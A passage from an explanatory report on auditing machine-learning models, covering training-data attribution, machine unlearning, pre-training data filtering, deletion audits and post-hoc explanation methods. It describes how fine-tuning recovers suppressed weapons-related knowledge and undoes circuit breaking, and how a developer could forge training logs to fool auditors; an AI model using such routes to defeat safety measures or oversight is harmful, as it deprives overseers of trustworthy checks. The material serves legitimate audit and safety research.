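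Retraining a 52-billion-weight model hundreds of times to check these estimates would be too expensive. The nearest evidence is EK-FAC's record on small models, which is weak. For *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 400 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on different subsets of a fine-tuning dataset, and EK-FAC's linear datamodeling score was 0.26. The broad patterns that Grosse and colleagues report average over many estimates, so they are probably more reliable than any claim that one document caused one answer.

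### Working backwards through training

In the same comparison, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) scored 0.98. It differs from earlier methods in both what it predicts and how it calculates the prediction. It fixes everything random about training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data always produces the same model and any difference after retraining must come from the data. It can therefore predict how one particular model would have turned out, while earlier methods could only predict the average over many training runs.

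They return to the definition of influence as the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight. They work through the training run from the last step to the first, instead of estimating influence from the curvature at the end of training. At each step they calculate how the weight on each example affected the final output, then add up the results to get the exact gradient of the output with respect to every example's weight. The algorithm, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues had run on models with up to 2 billion parameters, comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025).

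For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 when the subsets left out 1% of the images, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97 on the fine-tuning data, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects accurately, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same chart.

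Attributing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this was about 15 minutes on one high-end chip, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every output, while the other two need hardly any more compute as the number of outputs grows, so MAGIC would take far more compute for thousands of outputs.

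MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is left out, for the same reason the straight line failed in the example of the mean. It only works if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small and steady effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by treating the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but then the method can't measure the effect of data used in those steps.

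More recently, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) has tried to reduce the computation required. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many outputs as easily as a single output, so the paper's methods measure a limited number of combinations and estimate the individual effects from them. With 500 outputs and 100 passes, the better method for predicting the results of retraining without 1% of the data scored 0.45 on an image classifier and 0.55 on a small language model. MAGIC scored 0.91 and 0.995 on the same tests with all 500 passes. The new method scored about half as high with a fifth of the passes, but it may still be worthwhile because the other methods tested that required less computation did worse.

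An auditor also usually wants to remove the examples at the top of the list, rather than a random 1% of the data, to see whether those examples matter. Quirke and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-weight model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens (pieces of text), mostly about biology. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped the model answer questions relevant to biological weapons. After they removed the top 10% and retrained, the loss on those questions rose by 0.062. Removing a random 10% raised it by only 0.003.

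These language-model experiments all concern fine-tuning. The near-perfect scores don't yet apply to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a chatbot learns most of its facts from trillions of tokens.

### Matching text instead

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the words in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the trillions of tokens of training data that the Allen Institute for AI has published for the OLMo family of language models.

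The system relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats with the other half. For a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps. The program searches for the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. BM25 is a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

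A search for exact text can establish with certainty that an output's words occur in the training data. But the search doesn't use the model's weights, so it can't show what the model learned from a matching document. If the same sentence appears on 200 websites, the model would probably have produced it without any particular one of them. A common phrase may match thousands of documents that had no special effect on the answer. If a user pasted the sentence into her question, the model may have copied it from there. A match on a long, distinctive passage is much better evidence that the model memorised it from the data, though it doesn't show which copy the model learned it from.

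Text matching can also miss a real source if the model learned a fact from a paraphrase or a text in another language. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. It did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

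Even so, text matching can beat methods based on gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. In one task, the model learned from the documents that a made-up function always returns a certain value. When each fact appeared in a single document, TRAK, a gradient-based method, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC, another gradient-based method, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, which matches text, did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

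Part of the decline may reflect correct estimates. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, and a leave-one-out estimate near zero would be correct. But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the calculation. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. For a word the model predicts with 99% probability, this shrinks the gradient to 1% of what it would otherwise be. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

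Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, this raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%. The new loss also helped in a retraining test on a different dataset, where removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the ten-token limit together raised the drop from 30% to 46%. The main attribution experiments took about 2,400 hours of computing on high-end chips and covered only single-token answers.

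The best method depends heavily on the test. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, and simple alternatives that don't estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The tests were meant to reduce the advantage gained from matching shared words, and Yu and colleagues cite this benchmark as a case where BM25 fell behind.

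### Who can run each method

The methods need quite different materials. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, saved during or at the end of training.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining and datamodels | Training data, training code, and computing power for one or many full runs | The developer, in practice for small models or fine-tuning |
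| MAGIC | Training data, training code, and a repeat of the run that saves its intermediate states | The developer, or outsiders who do their own fine-tuning |
| SOURCE, an approximate version of working backwards | Training data, gradients and several checkpoints | The developer, or outsiders if the checkpoints are public |
| TRAK, EK-FAC and similar methods | Training data, gradients and at least the final weights | Anyone who has both the weights and the data |
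| OLMoTrace | The full training text and the output, but no weights | Anyone who has the text |

In a comparison by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE scored 0.39, which placed it between EK-FAC and MAGIC. They generally recommend whichever method comes closest to working through the full training run within the user's budget. But they note that outsiders have only the final checkpoint for Llama and Qwen, so MAGIC and SOURCE work only on fine-tuning that the outsiders do themselves.

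Missing data is a bigger obstacle than missing checkpoints. Someone who downloads a model's weights can compute the gradient for any answer, but without the training data she has nothing to compare it with. She could compute the influence of a document she suspects, but she would learn little about the model's history unless she could also establish that the document was in the training data. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't even compute the gradients. She can search public text for matching phrases, but she has to ask the provider to run any further analysis and trust its report.

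## Changing the training data after the model is built

If a lender deletes a borrower's record from its files, the eleven weights of its loan formula don't change. Training used the record to set the weights, but the formula doesn't look anything up when it scores an applicant. The same is true of a chatbot and the documents it was trained on. Correcting the test data changes the accuracy that the developer measures, but not the model. A developer could therefore truthfully tell the 2019 expert group that it can update its data, while its customers keep using a model built from the old data.

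This became a legal problem in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is still debated. Researchers in machine unlearning try to make a trained model behave as if its developer had never used certain data.

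The developer can't simply subtract a record's contribution. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so a record used at step 100 affects every later step, including those that use only other people's records. The main options are:

| Option | What the developer does | What remains of the deleted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the data | No direct effect, though similar records may teach the model the same things |
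| Partial retraining | Retrains only those parts of the model that used the data | The same as after full retraining |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights | Some residue, which a proof can limit for simple models |
| Further training | Continues training on corrected data | Unknown, because the old data shaped the starting weights |
| Withdrawal | Stops using the model and destroys the weights | Nothing, unless copies survive elsewhere |

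### Retraining only part of a model

Partial retraining works only if the developer prepares for it before training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

1. The developer divides the training data at random into separate parts called shards. A million records might make ten shards of 100,000.
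2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information during training, so each record affects only one of them.
3. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights, continues with the first two slices together and saves again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. To answer a query, it runs all ten models and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.
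5. To delete a record, it finds the record's shard, goes back to the weights saved just before the record's slice came in, and trains from there without the record.

One deletion therefore requires retraining one model out of ten. If ten people ask for deletion and the developer handles the requests together, some will probably fall in the same shard. The chance that a given shard contains none of the ten records is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

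10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

The developer saves only about a third of the work of full retraining. With 30 requests, it would retrain 9.6 shards on average and save almost nothing. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, the savings likewise disappeared once there were about three times as many requests as shards.

Slicing saves less work. Suppose a shard has four slices and the developer makes the same number of passes through the data at each stage. Later stages take longer because they use more data. A deletion from the last slice therefore takes 40% of the work of retraining the shard, and a deletion from the first takes 100%. The average is 75%. More slices help a little, but the average can't fall below two-thirds.

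SISA also tends to reduce accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.4 times as fast as full retraining for 39 deletions, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points.

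They could avoid most of this loss by starting from a network already trained on public images and using SISA only for the final stage. With ten shards, the same measure fell by less than one point on a different set of photographs. But the guarantee then covers only the final stage. If someone's picture was among the public images, the developer would still have to retrain the original network to remove its influence.

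Random sharding also works poorly when a fault affects many records. If the lender's faulty branch supplied 400 records, they will almost certainly be spread over all ten shards, and the lender will have to retrain everything. Keeping each branch's records together would have worked better. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest similarly grouping the records of people who are likely to request deletion, but warn that this may make the model less fair. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to the removal of a whole category of images.

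According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee that standard SISA exactly removes a record's effect also requires that people choose their deletions without reacting to the models the developer has released. If they do react, their requests can carry information about the deleted data. The paper addresses this by drawing each shard independently of the others.

### Removing a record from the existing weights

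Approximate unlearning avoids retraining, but it raises the question of how close to a retrained model is close enough. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, answer it with a definition. Because training usually involves randomness, the definition compares probabilities rather than single sets of weights. Let A be the training procedure, D the data, x the record to remove, M the removal method and T any set of possible models. The method achieves certified removal if, for every choice of D, x and T,

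e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the probability of getting a model in T by training on everything and then removing x. The denominator is the probability of getting one by training without x. If ε is 0.1, the ratio must lie between about 0.90 and 1.11. Anyone who examines the weights then learns very little about whether x was in the data, whatever test they use. A weaker version lets the bound fail with a small probability δ.

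A removal method can bring the weights close to those of a retrained model and still reveal information about the deleted data. Suppose the lender's records have a column for lighthouse keepers, and only one borrower is a lighthouse keeper. Without her record, training would leave that column's weight at exactly zero. If the removal method leaves it at 0.001, the predictions hardly change, but anyone who sees the weights can tell that the data included a lighthouse keeper.

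For simple models, Guo and colleagues use one correction step, closely related to the influence function:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* stands for the existing weights, Δ is the gradient of the removed record's loss, and H is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining records. In the earlier example of the mean of 2, 4 and 9, Δ for the number 9 is again −4, but H is now 2 because only two numbers remain. The new value is 5 − 4/2 = 3, which is exactly the mean of 2 and 4.

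The step is exact when the loss is a parabola, as it is here. The loan formula's loss isn't one, so a small error remains, and its direction might reveal something about the deleted borrower. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training, so this method also requires preparation. Their bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so a lender that receives many requests will eventually have to retrain or accept a weaker guarantee.

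Differential privacy, which means training so that no single record can affect the model much, also meets the definition. The developer can then leave the model unchanged when somebody asks for a record to be deleted. But Guo and colleagues note that most models trained this way lose a lot of accuracy.

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) extends these guarantees, using a definition that allows them to fail for a small fraction of possible datasets. But there is still no comparable guarantee for the weights of a large neural network. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that, for such networks, Guo and colleagues' method relies on a network that the developer has already trained, either on public data that the guarantee doesn't cover or with differential privacy.

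### Unlearning in language models

According to Bogen and colleagues, most methods that researchers call unlearning for language models try to stop the model from producing certain outputs, by training it further, editing its weights or filtering what it writes. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, because these methods don't try to remove the effect of any training data. Methods that provably remove the effect of data, such as SISA, usually have to be in place from the start of training, so developers can't apply them to a finished model such as Llama 3.

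If a law requires a developer to remove data, suppressing it in the model's output isn't enough. Removing the data also doesn't guarantee that the model won't output the same information. For example, a developer could delete a patient's records and retrain its model from scratch. This fully meets the usual definition of deletion, because her data has no effect on the new weights. But if a user describes the patient's age, address and background, the model might still correctly guess her illness from what it learned about similar people.

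Copyright raises the same difficulty. Bogen and colleagues show that a model can draw a character without being trained on unlicensed copyrighted pictures of it. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without such pictures of Mickey Mouse, although he appears in some personal photographs in its training data. Removing more data would help, but the developer would have to decide where to stop. To remove Spiderman, it could delete official pictures, photographs of people in costume, or everything about comic books and spiders. Each further deletion would take away more of what the model was supposed to know. An output filter has a different problem, since it must contain information about Spiderman to recognise him.

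Researchers usually score unlearning by testing the model before and after. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could be relevant to weapons or attacks. The more questions the model gets wrong after unlearning, the better the method scores. Researchers also give the model a general knowledge test to check that the method hasn't damaged its other knowledge.

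These scores can be misleading. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the four-option biology questions, where random guessing would get 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They made a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

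Even a well-designed test of this kind only shows what the model does when asked a question. An examiner with the weights can also train the model a little more to see whether the knowledge comes back, which it usually does. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on models whose developers had tried to make such knowledge hard to recover, and report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer were consistently enough to recover it. To explain this, they cite Jain and others, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more training removes the wrapper.

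Their experiments fit this explanation. They tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text and keep them unchanged on harmless text. It worked well against ordinary questions but quickly stopped working after further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company that fine-tunes such a model for its own business could therefore undo the protection by accident.

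### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens if the developer removes the text before training. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. One used all the data and the others used filtered versions, so the comparison is similar to full retraining with a large group of documents left out.

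The filter had two stages. The first used a list of technical terms that another language model had collected from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program searched the training data and flagged any document with at least two of these terms, which was only about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the language model.

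The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the data for the last part of training. A weaker version used the classifier in the last part and removed only 5% of that data, because the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents. Both versions err on the side of removing too much.

On the test where models rate answers separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on the multiple-choice version. But when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with circuit breaking or similar protections. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia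 articles made no difference.

This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was absent from the weights, though the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to build a weapon, and the models were small by current standards. Filtered models could still answer the questions when given the relevant passage, as a chatbot with a search tool would be. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the passage.

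O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge instead of leaving it out. They had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with false information, and mixed the results into the last part of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing, and that rewriting each document separately never gave the models a consistent set of false beliefs. Training a model on corrected text has a different aim, but the new text may not overwrite what the model learned from the old.

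Filtering also doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The developer has to know what to leave out before training, and if it finds a problem later, it has to pay for another training run.

### Showing that a deletion took place

Suppose a hospital asks a company to delete a patient's scan, and the company replies that it has retrained its model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor can't confirm this from the new weights.

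At each step in training a neural network, the program usually averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the result to update the weights. Different batches can have the same average gradient. For a model that estimates a mean, a batch containing 3 and 7 moves the estimate exactly as far as one containing 4 and 6. If somebody asks the company that trained the model to delete the 7, the company can claim that it used 4 and 6 instead. The final weights would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from them which batch was used.

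The auditor could ask for the training log, with the batch and the weights at every step, and repeat some of the steps. But a dishonest company can go through the log and replace each batch that contains the deleted example with another that has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they prove that larger batches make it easier. If the gradients of single examples vary around their average with total variance σ², then for a batch of b examples

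P(distance from the average ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (bt²)

Making the batch ten times as large reduces this bound to a tenth of its size. When batches are large enough, nearly all of them change the weights by almost the same amount, so the company has many batches it could use as substitutes.

The researchers tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their program drew random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose effect on the weights was closest to that of the original batch. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from those in the log by about one part in a million on their measure of distance. They conclude that whether a model has unlearned data depends on the procedure that produced it, so an auditor has to check that procedure.

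*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the known attacks are easier to catch than this result suggests. An honest log doesn't reproduce perfectly either, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. But these errors are often thousands of times smaller, or more, than the errors from forged batches, so an auditor who tolerates only errors of the smaller size would detect the forgeries. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding a perfect substitute made of valid examples is too hard in practice, though they haven't proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless somebody has engineered the data.

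All of this helps only an auditor who has the log. The 2021 argument still holds for anyone who has just the weights. A full log is also very large. At two bytes per weight, one saved copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, and the auditor needs a copy for each step she wants to repeat.

Cryptography might make this easier. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system of zero-knowledge proofs that would let a company prove it carried out a deletion correctly without revealing its data. The system also includes defences against two known kinds of forging. But Thudi and colleagues point out that proving which data a computation used doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company could first look for substitute batches and then actually train on them. The auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

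Another approach is to change what the auditor tests. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that auditors generally can't check whether a model meets definitions of unlearning that compare it with a retrained one, and proposes a statistical condition on the model's outputs instead. Such a test could show that the outputs no longer reveal certain information, but not that the company had deleted anything from its files.

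### Deletion orders and planned updates

US regulators have sometimes avoided these difficulties by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

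With an order like this, nobody has to work out how much a particular photograph affected the weights. It also takes away whatever the company gained by breaking the law, which deleting only the raw data would not do. But if the unlawful data is a small part of the whole, the company also loses everything the model learned from the rest. Bogen and colleagues think that erasing an entire model because one person asked for deletion would probably go too far. A destruction order also can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded, and the regulator still has to find out whether the company complied. In the Everalbum case, the FTC required a sworn statement, which makes lying risky but isn't a technical check.

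The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants manufacturers of medical AI to be able to improve their products without making them unsafe. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new review, and retraining a model can be such a change. In 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its final guidance on AI software, issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

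Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays, and it expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might allow it to add images from these scanners to the training data and retrain the model. In the plan, the manufacturer would describe how it will collect and label the images, which separate test images it will use, and how many fractures the new version must find before release. If the new version meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it also wants the software to look for tumours, which the plan doesn't mention, it would normally have to apply to the FDA again.

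Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the procedure before the new weights exist and can require the manufacturer to keep records of each update. This helps a regulator judge whether the next version will work, but not whether a patient's old scan still affects the model, because a manufacturer can meet every accuracy target in its plan by continuing to train weights that were already trained on the scan.

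## Explaining single decisions after the fact

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know why. With the eleven-weight loan formula, an analyst can answer by listing what each fact added to the sum. A neural network has no such list, so developers often run a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of its decisions. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of the whole system global. They argue that the right explanation depends on who needs it. If a partly self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist, the driver only needs to know that she must intervene, while an engineer investigating a crash needs to know in detail how the car made its decision.

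Most local methods are forms of feature attribution. They give each feature of the input, such as a fact about the applicant, a word or a pixel, a number that is supposed to measure how much it affected the decision.

### Methods that only query the model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and presents the weights as the explanation. The weighted sum describes the model's behavior only for data similar to this applicant's. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on tabular data, used 1,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation.

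SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. Suppose a model with two features gives an output of 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 0.9 with both. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

first feature: ((0.5 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.4)) / 2 = (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4

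second feature: ((0.4 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.5)) / 2 = (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3

The contributions add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Alone, the two features would raise the output by 0.3 and 0.2. Having both adds another 0.2, which SHAP splits evenly between them. As a result, the first feature's 0.4 doesn't match the effect of any actual change. Removing it from the complete application would lower the output by 0.5.

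Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP substitutes values from a baseline, a set of other examples usually taken from the training data, and averages the outputs. Ten features give 1,024 combinations to try, and with many more features the program has to sample combinations instead of trying them all.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of explanation, one that describes what would have led to another decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. The loan applicant discussed earlier had missed two payments and scored 0.60, below the threshold of 0.70. With one missed payment, her sum z would have been 1.2 and her score 0.77, so the lender could tell her that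 she would have got the loan if she had missed one fewer payment.

Anyone who can query a model can find such a counterfactual by trying out changes to the input. Ideally it changes as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues note that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one, since the smallest change may involve something the applicant can't alter.

### Methods that use gradients

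Other methods need white-box access, because they use the model's gradients. The simplest takes the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. For an image, colouring each pixel according to its gradient produces a saliency map.

A gradient only describes small changes. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 for each year in employment up to five years and then stays flat. For an applicant with ten years, the gradient is zero, because an eleventh year would add nothing. The method of integrated gradients instead compares her with a baseline b, such as someone with no years in employment:

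contribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average gradient for feature j on the straight line from b to x

Here the gradient is 0.1 for the first half of the line and zero for the second, so its average is 0.05. Multiplying by ten years gives 0.5, the total her employment added to the score. The gradient of zero at ten years is also correct, but it measures how much the score would change if her employment were slightly longer or shorter.

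Two variations appear in many of the tests. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it works backwards through the layers.

### Saliency maps from networks with random weights

A saliency map for a photograph of a bird often looks convincing because it outlines the bird. But the outline is already in the photograph, so the map might look much the same whatever the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so any map that depended on that learning should have changed.

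The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps throughout. With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible after several stages because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which preserves the image's structure even when the gradient is random. However, the signs, which mark pixels as evidence for or against a label, lost any relation to the original map almost at once.

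In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

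*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a clearly different map for a network with random weights. A method that fails the test on ordinary photographs may therefore still work on other tasks. Passing the test isn't strong evidence that a method works either, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

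### Looking for a fault that nobody has described

Developers often want explanations to find out whether a model relies on a spurious cue, meaning something that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted such cues. In one dataset, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag. In other versions they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead, and they ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

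They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time. They then compared the defective model's maps with those of normal models, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

For the tag on hand X-rays, the defective model's maps resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 across the four methods tested. But maps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison, so an analyst could easily conclude that a normal model was using the tag. On X-rays without a tag, the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The lower scores mean that the maps did differ, but in practice an analyst has only one model and can't make this comparison. All the methods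 performed poorly on the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how far a model's predictions depend on a concept that the user chooses. TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. Ranking training images by influence also required the user to know the cue and choose an image that contained it.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives participants' median answer when asked whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

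| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious about defective models, but only people who received both the warning and TCAV explanations tended to reject those models. People who saw influential training images gave a median rating of 3 whether or not the model was defective.

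*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a score that works for all types of explanation and argues that some types may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Even then, someone has to notice the relevant difference and recognise it as a fault.

### When explanations conflict

An analyst might try to catch a bad explanation by comparing several explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always compared several methods, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One described an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

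Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP scored large patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

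Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient and an integrated gradient can differ and both be right, as in the employment example, because they answer different questions, but the analyst has to know which question she is asking. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the explanations agree more. That would make the analyst's work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A model's owner can also manipulate these explanations, for instance to make a biased model look fair.

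### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP and integrated gradients appeal to many users because of their mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these properties, completeness and linearity, severely limit what the methods can reveal. Completeness means that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own.

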